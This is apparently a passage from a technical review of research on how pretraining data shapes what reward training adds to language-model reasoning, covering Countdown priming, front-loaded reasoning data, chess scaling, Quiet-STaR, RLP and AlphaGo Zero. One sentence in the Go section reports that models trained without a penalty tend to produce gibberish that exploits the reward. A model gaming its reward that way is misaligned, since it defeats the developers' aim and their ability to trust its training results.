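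These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, nearly all from the Qwen family. The problems were almost entirely mathematical, and Venhoff and colleagues say their types of reasoning step also lean towards mathematics. Pretraining might already give a much larger model better judgement, leaving RLVR less to add. Much longer reward training might also teach new kinds of step, which a few vectors or borrowed tokens probably couldn't reproduce.

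## Experiments that vary the pretraining

Some researchers have varied the pretraining text and kept the later training the same. Any difference between the resulting models comes from the text or from chance, so these experiments give the strongest evidence about cause. But pretraining is expensive, so the models are small, and some were pretrained only on invented word problems or records of chess games.

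### Two base models and a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) first compared two existing base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by giving them the same reward training on a game called Countdown. The player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires a lot of searching but little mathematical knowledge.

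Both models started with low scores. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini then labelled four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. In the example, working backwards would mean noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and looking for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers. Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. Using a larger Llama model only partly helped, since the version with 70 billion parameters still rarely backtracked.

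Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify a cause, so the researchers changed Llama. Before the reward training, they fine-tuned it on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama went on to match or beat Qwen. When the solutions were empty, or padded to the same length with meaningless tokens, it stayed at 30–35%.

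Example solutions that displayed the habits worked just as well when all their final answers were wrong. Llama evidently needed a way of searching that rewards could then strengthen, rather than more correct examples to imitate. When the examples included all four habits, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

This priming is a form of post-training, so the group also ran a test closer to pretraining. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort mathematical web pages into a set rich in the four habits and a control set with almost none, then to rewrite both sets as questions followed by thoughts and answers. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other, then applied the usual reward training. The version trained on the habit-rich set did about as well as Qwen, while the control version improved little.

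The two sets had the same format, amount of text and rewriter, so the habits are the most likely cause of the difference. But the rewriting may have made the habits more explicit than they were on the original pages, and the result comes from one small model and one game. The result is still more informative than another gain by a Qwen model, since Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are random.

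A pretraining run of ten trillion tokens is more than a million times as long as either set. Training on a great deal of ordinary text had not taught Llama these habits strongly enough for it to use them, but a very small amount of text concentrated on them made up for that. Gandhi and colleagues also looked for the habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent. This supports the complaint that published text mostly leaves out the process of reasoning, though the Llama result suggests that a little additional text can make up for the omission.

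*OctoThinker* (2025) applies a larger version of this treatment to Llama. In the first of two mid-training stages, the model improves steadily at mathematics. In the second, the developers split it into branches, train each on different text, and gradually lower the learning rate, which gives the new text more influence. The branches share all their training up to the split, so differences between them come from the text used after it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that Llama models with this kind of mid-training did about as well under reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. Llama's architecture is therefore unlikely to be the reason it had lagged behind.

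### Reasoning data from the start

Mid-training happens after a model has learned most of what it knows. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia instead included reasoning data from the start of pretraining. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on a general collection of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, worked answers to questions made up 20% of the text.

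| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Curated: 1.2 million long solutions by strong models | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse: 336 billion tokens of mixed quality | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Every model in this table was fine-tuned on the curated solutions. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores can't be compared across the two columns.

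The study's headline figures mix different units and different groups of models. After pretraining, the three models with reasoning data averaged 8.35 points more than the baseline, a relative lead of 16%. After fine-tuning, the lead was 9.3 percentage points, averaged over several fine-tuning sets. The lead of about 19% after reinforcement learning is also in percentage points (averages of 56.7 and 37.9), but it compares only the best of the three models with the baseline.

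Akter and colleagues conclude that the advantage widens at every stage of post-training, but their figures don't support this for reinforcement learning. On the eight tests used both before and after it, the best model led the baseline by about 20.8 points after fine-tuning and 18.7 after reinforcement learning. The best model's average hardly changed during that stage. The study is therefore good evidence that early reasoning data helps a model learn more from imitating solutions, but it shows little about learning from rewards.

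Part of the final lead also comes from a decline in the baseline. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two sets of exam questions across many subjects, the baseline averaged 47.1 after pretraining and 38.9 at the end. The researchers ran the tests differently at the two stages, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the final lead isn't purely a difference in reasoning.

Doubling the baseline's fine-tuning data raised its average score to 34.0, still 3.3 points below the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data and 17 points below the best. Most of the remaining gap to the weakest model was in programming. In science, the baseline scored slightly higher than that model, at 40.7 against 40.0.

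This shows that catching up isn't easy, but the paper's claim that fine-tuning can't replace early exposure goes too far. The other models' pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. The doubling added 4.8 million examples. Even if every example had filled the 32,000-token limit, they would total only about 154 billion tokens, and most were probably much shorter. A fair test would give the baseline as much reasoning data after pretraining as the other models got during it.

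In pretraining, the diverse collection beat the curated solutions by 9 points, but in fine-tuning the curated solutions did better. When the researchers fine-tuned the three reasoning models on each set in turn, the curated solutions led to an average of 45.0 and the diverse collection to 31.5. Repetition may explain part of the diverse collection's advantage in pretraining. The 1.2 million curated solutions would have to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens, so the model must have trained on the same ones several times.

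### A separate signal, delivered as text?

All of these results are compatible with the view that reasoning needs its own training signal. The models learned by next-token prediction, but other models wrote or rewrote much of the added text. Strong models, presumably trained with rewards themselves, wrote Nvidia's curated solutions, and another model rewrote the web pages for Llama. On this view, the developers put the extra signal in the data instead of in a reward.

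The objection is right about where much of the text came from. In Nvidia's study, the baseline, which was trained on ordinary web pages along with other mathematics and code, did worst, so the study is not evidence that ordinary web pages teach reasoning.

Malach proved that a next-token predictor can learn a procedure if the text shows its steps, and these experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. They therefore don't show that next-token prediction is the wrong way to learn. There is also no sharp line between found text and text made to teach reasoning. Teachers write worked examples, editors cut bad arguments from textbooks, and developers choose which web pages to keep. All of these push a model towards good reasoning before anyone trains it with rewards.

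The experiment with rewritten web pages also counts partly against the objection. The same model rewrote both sets, and the difference between them came from documents that were already online. People do write down checks and false starts, though not very often.

It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on text from reward-trained models. None of these studies compares equal numbers of worked solutions by people and by such models. The objection would be much weaker if solutions by people worked as well, and much stronger if they gave only a small part of the gain.

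### Word problems built from graphs

Even a developer who knows every source in a web collection can't list all the skills a model could learn from it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this difficulty by generating all of their models' training data. A program draws a graph of quantities, some calculated from others, and uses a template to turn it into a word problem. Suppose the first quantity is 2, the second is 4 more than the first, and the third is three times the second. A zoo template could turn this into a problem about 2 elephants, 6 lions and 18 monkeys, while a school template could use the same calculation for music, art and maths teachers.

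The number of operations (two in this example) measures a problem's depth, and the template sets its context. The researchers can therefore make problems deeper without changing the context, or change the context without changing the calculation. They count a solution as correct only if every step matches the graph and the final answer is right, so lucky guesses can't inflate pass@k.

In the first experiment, a model with 100 million parameters was pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Copies of it then each received reward training on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

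| Test problems | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Better pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Better pass@128 after practice on 11–14 |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none within 128 attempts | Better pass@128 after practice on 11–14 |

In the last row, which matters most, the model learned to solve problems that were deeper than any it had practised on and that its base version almost never solved. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%, apparently in percentage points. The useful practice problems were at the "edge of competence", where a model usually fails a problem at the first attempt but sometimes solves it when given many attempts. Practice on problems the model had already mastered, or on ones far beyond it, didn't reliably have this effect. The coverage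 theory would predict this pattern.

The researchers use this result to reconcile earlier findings, which may differ because pretraining text covers some of the tasks better than others. Yang Yue and colleagues saw no gain at large $k$ on mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers well. ProRL and the Manufactoria experiment found new abilities on unusual puzzles that pretraining text hardly covers.

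A lack of room for improvement is a good explanation for why reward training sometimes adds nothing at large $k$, but it doesn't explain why some reward-trained models did worse there than their base models.

#### How much prior exposure is enough

A second experiment varied the pretraining and kept the reward training the same. Pretraining included problems of every depth from 2 to 20 in context A, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in context B. The researchers varied how many context B problems they included. The reward training then used both contexts equally, at all depths.

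Models that saw no B in pretraining, or only 0.1%, failed to transfer their skills to B. With 1%, they could learn even problems with 20 operations, and the paper reports gains in pass@128 of up to 60%. On the deeper problems, many of the correct solutions had structures unlike those the models had seen in A, so the models weren't just reusing solutions from A with different nouns.

Half of the reward training was on B, so the models that failed had plenty of practice problems. They probably produced too few correct solutions to learn from the rewards. Very simple examples were enough to fix this, because the models could already do deep calculations in A.

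The 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to web text, however, because the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, and in a run of 10 trillion tokens a subject would reach that amount with a share of 0.001%.

#### Dividing a budget between mid-training and rewards

The third experiment compared mid-training, reward training and mixtures of the two at equal cost. To make the costs comparable, the researchers converted reward training into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens,

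$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N r L,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r = 6$ the number of solutions the model writes for each, and $L = 2{,}048$ the length allowed for each solution. One problem in reward training therefore costs as much as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training.

Both kinds of training used problems with 11–14 operations. On test problems of that depth, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on reward training gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15–20 operations, the reverse split did best. Mid-training followed by reward training beat reward training alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems, so spending some of the budget on worked examples first helped even well beyond the practised depth.

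Adding a reward for correct steps to the usual reward for a correct answer also raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15–20 operations.

These experiments identify causes more cleanly than any study of web-trained models, but they can't show what models learn from web text, because the models in them read only problems with complete, correct solutions. Deliberate reasoning also involves more than carrying out a longer calculation, but these solutions go directly from the given quantities to the answer, so the models didn't need to try an approach and abandon it.

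### Chess games as pretraining text

Records of chess games are closer to ordinary text in that they contain the moves people played but not the thinking behind them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* to study how the amount of pretraining affects what training with rewards can add.

Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, went through three stages:

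1. In pretraining, a model predicted the next token in games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a marker for special cases such as check.
2. In fine-tuning, it learned to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. The continuations came from a pretrained model, arranged as a tree, so no outside chess program supplied the search.
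3. In reward training, it solved puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

The researchers applied this to models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, stopping pretraining at different points. That gave 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training. They summarised the results in a formula:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

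Here $R$ is the predicted pass@1 on fairly hard puzzles, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the number of computing operations used in reward training, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss on games the model hasn't seen. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of $10^{20}$ operations. $f$ gives the score at that amount of reward training, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in it.

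Suppose a model has $f = 0.40$ and $g = 0.10$. The formula predicts 40% after $10^{20}$ operations of reward training, 30% after $10^{19}$ and 20% after $10^{18}$.

Pretraining affects two parts of the formula. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reward training, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest reference amount and 0.93 at the smallest. The slope $g$ also rose with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Models pretrained on more games therefore both finished higher and improved faster, which directly supports the claim that pretraining reduces the amount of later training needed. A model that gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in reward training needs 100 times as much to gain 10 points, while a model that gains 10 points from each tenfold increase needs only 10 times as much.

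#### The best split of computing

To find the best way to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reward training, Shen and colleagues combined their formula for the result with a standard scaling law for pretraining loss and searched over model sizes, budgets and splits. The predicted best share for reward training was about 20% at the smallest budget at which a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, and about 28% at the smallest budget at which a 680-million-parameter model was. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

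This is because each stage has diminishing returns. Training a weak model on rewards is wasteful because it seldom succeeds, so early on it is better to keep pretraining. Later, further pretraining lowers the loss only a little, so more of the budget should go to training on rewards.

That holds for pass@1. On pass@16, reward training barely improved the larger models' scores and sometimes slightly lowered them, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. Developers who want at least one good solution among many would therefore divide compute between pretraining and reward training differently from those who want a single reliable answer.

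None of these shares should be applied to the largest language models, because the search stopped at $10^{21}$ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining alone takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is 6,000 times as many.

The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve by a straight line. In the example above, the line passes 100% at $10^{26}$ operations. The researchers already saw the slopes flatten on easy puzzles as strong models approached the maximum. Chess is also an unusually convenient test case, with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, a single right answer to each puzzle, and no need for world knowledge. The trend may go in the same direction for language models, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

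A small test with language gives some support for the direction of this effect. The group trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions along the way, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. All 14 then received identical fine-tuning and reward training, and those with more pretraining again improved faster and finished with higher scores. Because every version came from one run on one mixture of text, the test shows the effect of the amount of text but not of its content.

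#### What rewards did to the moves

Chess also lets researchers see how training changes each decision. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@1 improved so much more than pass@16.

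Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before they were promoted, which is true of some of them. But a move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. Many of the promoted moves would count as within reach on the pass@k tests described earlier. Solving a whole puzzle is harder because the model has to find every move in a row.

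The researchers also tested whether reward training had simply sharpened the models' earlier probabilities, as power sampling does. It had sharpened them on average, but the amount varied a lot between positions, and a single exponent fitted the changes only moderately well. The models learned to consider more and better alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

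### Starting rewards early

If pretraining mainly makes rewards more effective, how little of it is enough? In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reward training directly to versions saved along the way.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. Reward training raised this to about 18% without any examples. By 10 billion tokens, reward training alone worked as well as the usual method of first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions to the practice problems and then training it with rewards.

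After between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve at all when the researchers changed only the random seed. The reported scores leave those runs out, so 18% is possible after so little pretraining, but a developer should not count on it.

High-quality mathematical text made up 20% of the mixture, so after four billion tokens the model had probably trained on about 800 million tokens of it. That is several times Patel's estimate of all the language a person takes in by adulthood. The experiment shows that reward training can start early on easy problems, but the pretraining text was much richer in mathematics than the web is.

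Reward training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model. When fine-tuning came first, reward training still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, not reward training itself, caused the narrowing that others have reported.

That may be true of their models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Yang Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in base models that had no separate fine-tuning stage, though it often appeared only after many more than 32 attempts. The findings may differ because Qwen's base models had already been pretrained on a lot of question-and-answer text, which may have had much the same effect as fine-tuning. It's also possible that the curves for the smaller model would have crossed if the researchers had drawn hundreds of samples.

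On the harder MATH problems, training with rewards alone worked less well than training on solutions to imitate. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text, started from a higher score but gained no more from rewards than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from rewards much larger, enough to match imitation. In this experiment, at least, pretraining data mattered more to the success of reward training than model size did.

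## Rewarding reasoning earlier, or training without internet text

Reward training needs problems whose answers a program can check. Most text contains few of those, but a program can check a prediction of the next token at any point in a document. Several groups have therefore had models write some thoughts partway through a document and then predict how it continues, rewarding them if the thoughts improved the prediction. If this works well enough, existing text could be used to train a model to deliberate, without worked solutions from people or other models.

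### A thought after every token

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, built on their earlier method STaR, in which a model explained its answers to set questions and then trained on the explanations that had led to correct ones. Quiet-STaR doesn't need questions. As the model goes through a web page, it does the following:

1. After every token, it writes several alternative short thoughts, each between two special markers.
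2. It predicts the continuation with and without each thought, and a small added network decides how to weight the two predictions.
3. Each thought earns a reward for predicting the next few tokens better than the average thought at that position.

If $p_j$ is the probability of the true continuation after thought $j$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the thoughts, the reward is

$$r_j = \log p_j - \log \bar p.$$

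Suppose the true continuation has a probability of 0.3 after one thought and 0.1 after another. The average is 0.2, so the rewards are +0.41 and −0.69, and training makes the better thought more likely. The researchers ignored negative rewards because this made training more stable.

One page in the training text described how magnesium reacts with nitrogen. Just before the page explained how to make magnesium nitride, the model wrote part of the equation for the reaction, which helped it predict that the procedure starts with heating the metal.

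Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a base model, on mathematical web pages. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They did not train it on either set. Training on a more general collection of web pages raised accuracy less, to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA.

The thoughts hardly improved the average prediction, but they helped noticeably with difficult tokens. This fits the argument that only a few tokens in a text require reasoning.

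Hidden thoughts didn't replace written working, though. The original Mistral-7B solved 40.6% of a sample of 128 GSM8K problems when it was told to work step by step and its answer was chosen by majority vote among eight solutions. Adding the hidden thoughts raised this to 47.7%, a difference of nine problems that could be due to chance. Quiet-STaR also takes a lot of compute, because the model generates many tokens for every token of text.

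### Guessing the next token for a reward

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. The model writes a chain of thought and then guesses how the text continues. It receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise.

Most tokens are too easy to predict to be worth the effort, so the researchers used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those. The text was 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. The model being trained made eight attempts to predict the next token at each position.

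At the hardest positions in held-out text, the trained model guessed the next token correctly 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the starting model predicting in the ordinary way. When the starting model tried to reason before guessing, it was right only 1.4% of the time. Much of the training must therefore have gone into learning an unfamiliar task.

The researchers also compared their method with ordinary next-token training on the same text. They then gave all three models the same RLVR and tested them on 200 problems with checkable answers:

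| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| After next-token training on the text | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| After reward training on the text | 56.3% | 58.3% |

The gap of over 45 points between the last two rows is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a base model, because the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. Ordinary training on much shorter human solutions probably taught it to stop reasoning at length. The 5-point gain over the starting model, about ten problems, is a better measure of what the rewards added. The comparison also matches the methods on text but not on computing, since writing eight chains of thought for one token takes far more computing than predicting it directly.

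It is also unclear how much of the model's thinking concerned the subject. In one passage about the magnitude of a vector, the text stopped at "go over some". The model considered "examples", "steps" and "methods" as common next words, and noted that educational texts often give examples after a formula. This is sensible reasoning about how people write rather than about vectors. A model that guesses "steps" when the author wrote "examples" also gets no reward, even though either word would have been fine.

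### Measuring how much a thought helps

RLP, a method from Nvidia, gives credit for partial improvement. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a thought $c$ before the next token $x$, and define the reward as the gain in log-likelihood,

$$r(c) = \ln P_{\text{now}}(x \mid h, c) - \ln P_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the text so far. The first term comes from the current model after it has written the thought. The second comes from a slightly older version of the same model that predicts the token immediately. After every training step, this older version moves 0.1% of the way towards the current one.

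Under RLP, a thought that raises the probability of the true token from 1% to 10% earns a reward of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Under an exact-match reward it would usually earn nothing, because a model that gives the right token a 10% chance will usually guess something else. On average, the RLP reward equals the amount by which the thought lowers the prediction loss, so the model is still learning to predict text, but it can think before predicting.

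In the experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens at one randomly chosen position in each document, and the training adjusted only the probabilities of the thoughts' tokens. The thoughts needed to be long. When the researchers limited them to 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5%, below the 34.2% that the base model scored without this training.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with ordinary next-token training, both with equal data and with equal compute. They started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and averaged scores across mathematics and science tests.

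| Further training | Amount of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction, equal data | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token prediction, equal computing | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP on the same collection | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |
| RLP on questions and answers from web pages | 170 million tokens | 42.1% |

RLP beat ordinary training by 8.4 points when both used the same amount of data, and by 5.3 points when both used the same amount of compute, with ordinary training using 35 times as much text. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding thoughts teaches models something that more next-token prediction doesn't teach as efficiently.

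RLP also outperformed the exact-match reward on the same base model, by 1.7 points with equal text and 7.2 points with equal compute. With equal text, the exact-match reward still raised the base model's score well above 34.2%, so it doesn't depend on starting from a model that already reasons at length.

There are reasons to discount the gains, however. Random rewards can raise a Qwen model's scores by strengthening habits it already has, and RLP uses a similar training algorithm, also with clipping. Running RLP with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the thoughts being useful. Also, the web text consisted of question-and-answer pairs drawn from web pages, and these pairs are much closer to the test problems than an ordinary page is.

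The advantage also shrank when all the models received the same post-training. The small Qwen model's lead over ordinary continued pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. With Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a larger Nvidia model, the researchers applied RLP to a version trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and compared it with the version trained on 20 trillion. RLP's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Some of the gains persisted after post-training, which is a more accurate description than Hatamizadeh and colleagues' claim that the gains compound with it.

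Much of the larger model's early gain was probably elicitation, since the base version seems to have known many of the answers without presenting them well. The larger model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 54.1% to 78.8% after RLP on only 250 million tokens, too little text to teach it so many facts. Ordinary post-training raised the comparison model's score from 54.1% to 73.6%.

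### Filling in the thoughts behind a text

A model can also work backwards from a finished text to the thoughts that might have led to it. This is easier than producing the thoughts before seeing the text, just as explaining a known solution is easier than finding one. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini passages from mathematical web pages and had it supply the background knowledge and missing steps behind each one.

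They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages and thoughts together, using ordinary next-token prediction. They chose it because its developers had not trained it specifically for mathematics. The thought came before its passage in about half the cases, which taught the model to think before writing, and after it in the rest, which taught the model to infer thoughts from text.

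Each version in the table trained on about 8 billion tokens, counting repeats. All but the second used the same 480 million tokens of original text.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Fresh text without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

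GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and the total amount of generated text was similar, so the last row's lead can't come only from imitating a stronger model. Keeping each thought with its passage evidently mattered, because GSM8K accuracy fell to 20.2% when the researchers used the same thoughts but separated them from the passages they explained.

Still, GPT-4o-mini had been through post-training, so these thoughts carried some of its benefits. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested whether TinyLlama could take over the job. After training on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, it wrote its own for a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens. For each passage $X$ it proposed four thoughts, and the program chose one with a probability proportional to

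$$w = \frac{p(Z)\, p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

Here $p(Z)$ is the probability that the model generates the thought before seeing the passage, $p(X \mid Z)$ is the probability of the passage given the thought, and $q(Z \mid X)$ is the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing the passage. If two thoughts differ only in that one makes the passage three times as probable, the program picks that one 75% of the time. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the model proposing some thoughts much more often than others.

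The researchers then retrained the original TinyLlama on the text with the chosen thoughts, used the retrained model to write better thoughts, and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH rose for at least three rounds and stayed above that of models trained on the original text alone. The process did not check whether answers were correct. After initial training on examples from GPT-4o-mini, the model improved its reasoning by finding thoughts that explained what people had written.

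Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, added written reasoning to the training documents from the start of pretraining. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One trained on ordinary documents. The other trained on about a third as many, each followed by an expert-style commentary from a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on ordinary documents solved 19.2% of GSM8K problems, and the one trained with commentaries solved 50.1%. After both were fine-tuned on the same set of R1's solutions, they scored 1.0% and 35.2%, respectively, on AIME 2024.

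The commentary came after the document, so it couldn't help the model predict the document. The second model in effect trained on a large amount of reasoning in R1's style, much like the models in the experiments that added worked solutions to pretraining. The result shows again that such text is valuable, but the model didn't have to discover any of the thoughts itself.

### How much preparation the rewards needed

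All the runs that rewarded thoughts began with a model that had already learned from text:

| Method | Starting point | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | Mistral-7B | Predicting the next few tokens better than the average thought |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | A 14-billion-parameter model that had imitated R1 | Guessing the next token exactly |
| RLP | Base models from the Qwen and Nemotron families | Raising the probability of the next token |

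Zelikman and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether their technique works on a model trained from scratch. A related method, described in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), rewards a model for predicting the next sentence, but the researchers first had to fine-tune the base model to follow instructions so that it could attempt the task.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used rewards with an untrained model. The experiment split documents into pieces of 128 tokens and had a 1.4-billion-parameter model continue the text. An existing post-trained model then compared these attempts with the original continuation and a rewritten one, and training favoured whichever it judged best. An untrained model's attempts are nearly always worst, so early training relied on the original and rewritten text. The model's own attempts began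 to be judged best only later.

In that run, the model therefore imitated text until it was good enough to benefit from rewards for its own writing. The judge compared continuations on quality, safety and accuracy, and a preference for coherent prose is only indirect evidence of better reasoning. Tan and colleagues describe a separate reasoning stage between pretraining and post-training, in which the model learns to write useful thoughts inside documents.

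These studies can't show that pretraining is unnecessary, but they are relevant to the objection that next-token prediction rewards plausible text instead of good reasoning. The objection is right that ordinary pretraining never gives a model practice in thinking before a prediction. In Quiet-STaR and RLP, the reward for that practice comes entirely from predicting text that people wrote, and no one checks the thoughts or supplies correct ones. The gains suggest that such text can provide a useful training signal, provided the model can already write some useful thoughts.

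### Go without human games

The best-known case for training without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and used no human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. They also trained a copy of the new network only on human games, and it predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played much better.

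Go gives a learner three things that language mostly doesn't:

- **Exact rules.** A program can work out the result of any move, so the learner can play millions of games without a person being involved.
- **A certain outcome.** Every finished game has a winner, and no one has to judge whether the play was good.
- **An opponent of matching strength.** A player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games, whether it is a beginner or the best in the world.

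The matched opponent lets learning start from the first game, because even when both players move at random, one of them wins and there is something to reinforce. A model that picks tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof. A formal proof checker supplies exact rules and a certain outcome, but it can't supply problems at a level where a beginner solves half of them. Most questions people ask in ordinary language don't have exact rules or a certain outcome either.

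AlphaGo Zero also differed from AlphaGo in its network and training procedure, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games. Han, Pari and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025). One program learned only from rewards. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players, then learned from rewards with a penalty for moving away from what it had imitated.

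The program that learned only from rewards won 66% of its games against the other with a mild penalty (a coefficient of 0.1) and 92% with a stricter one (0.5). Han and colleagues conclude that imitating people can trap a learner in a "local minimum", a set of habits that small changes can't improve on. They suspect that pretraining on internet text does the same to language models.

But the results vary so much with the penalty that the penalty probably causes much of the harm. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both programs could reach the same level. They keep it because language models trained without one tend to produce gibberish that exploits the reward. This doesn't always happen. Dong and colleagues set the penalty to zero, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues got slightly better results without it (42.2% against about 41.4%). Developers can often let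 a model move further from human examples without giving up the head start.

### The case for learning to reason before learning language

Han and colleagues tested six language models on very simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages, to show that the models reason less flexibly than they seem to. Brainf\*\*k, or BF, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a section. Befunge places its instructions on a grid, and the program can run through them in any direction. The prompts gave the full rules and worked examples.

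| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| BF: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
| BF: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| BF: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorials | 0% | 0% |

These scores come from prompts with up to ten examples. The four other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, solved almost none of the BF tasks. All six could easily have written the same programs in Python, so Han and colleagues argue that the models had learned to program in familiar languages without learning the general procedures behind the programs.

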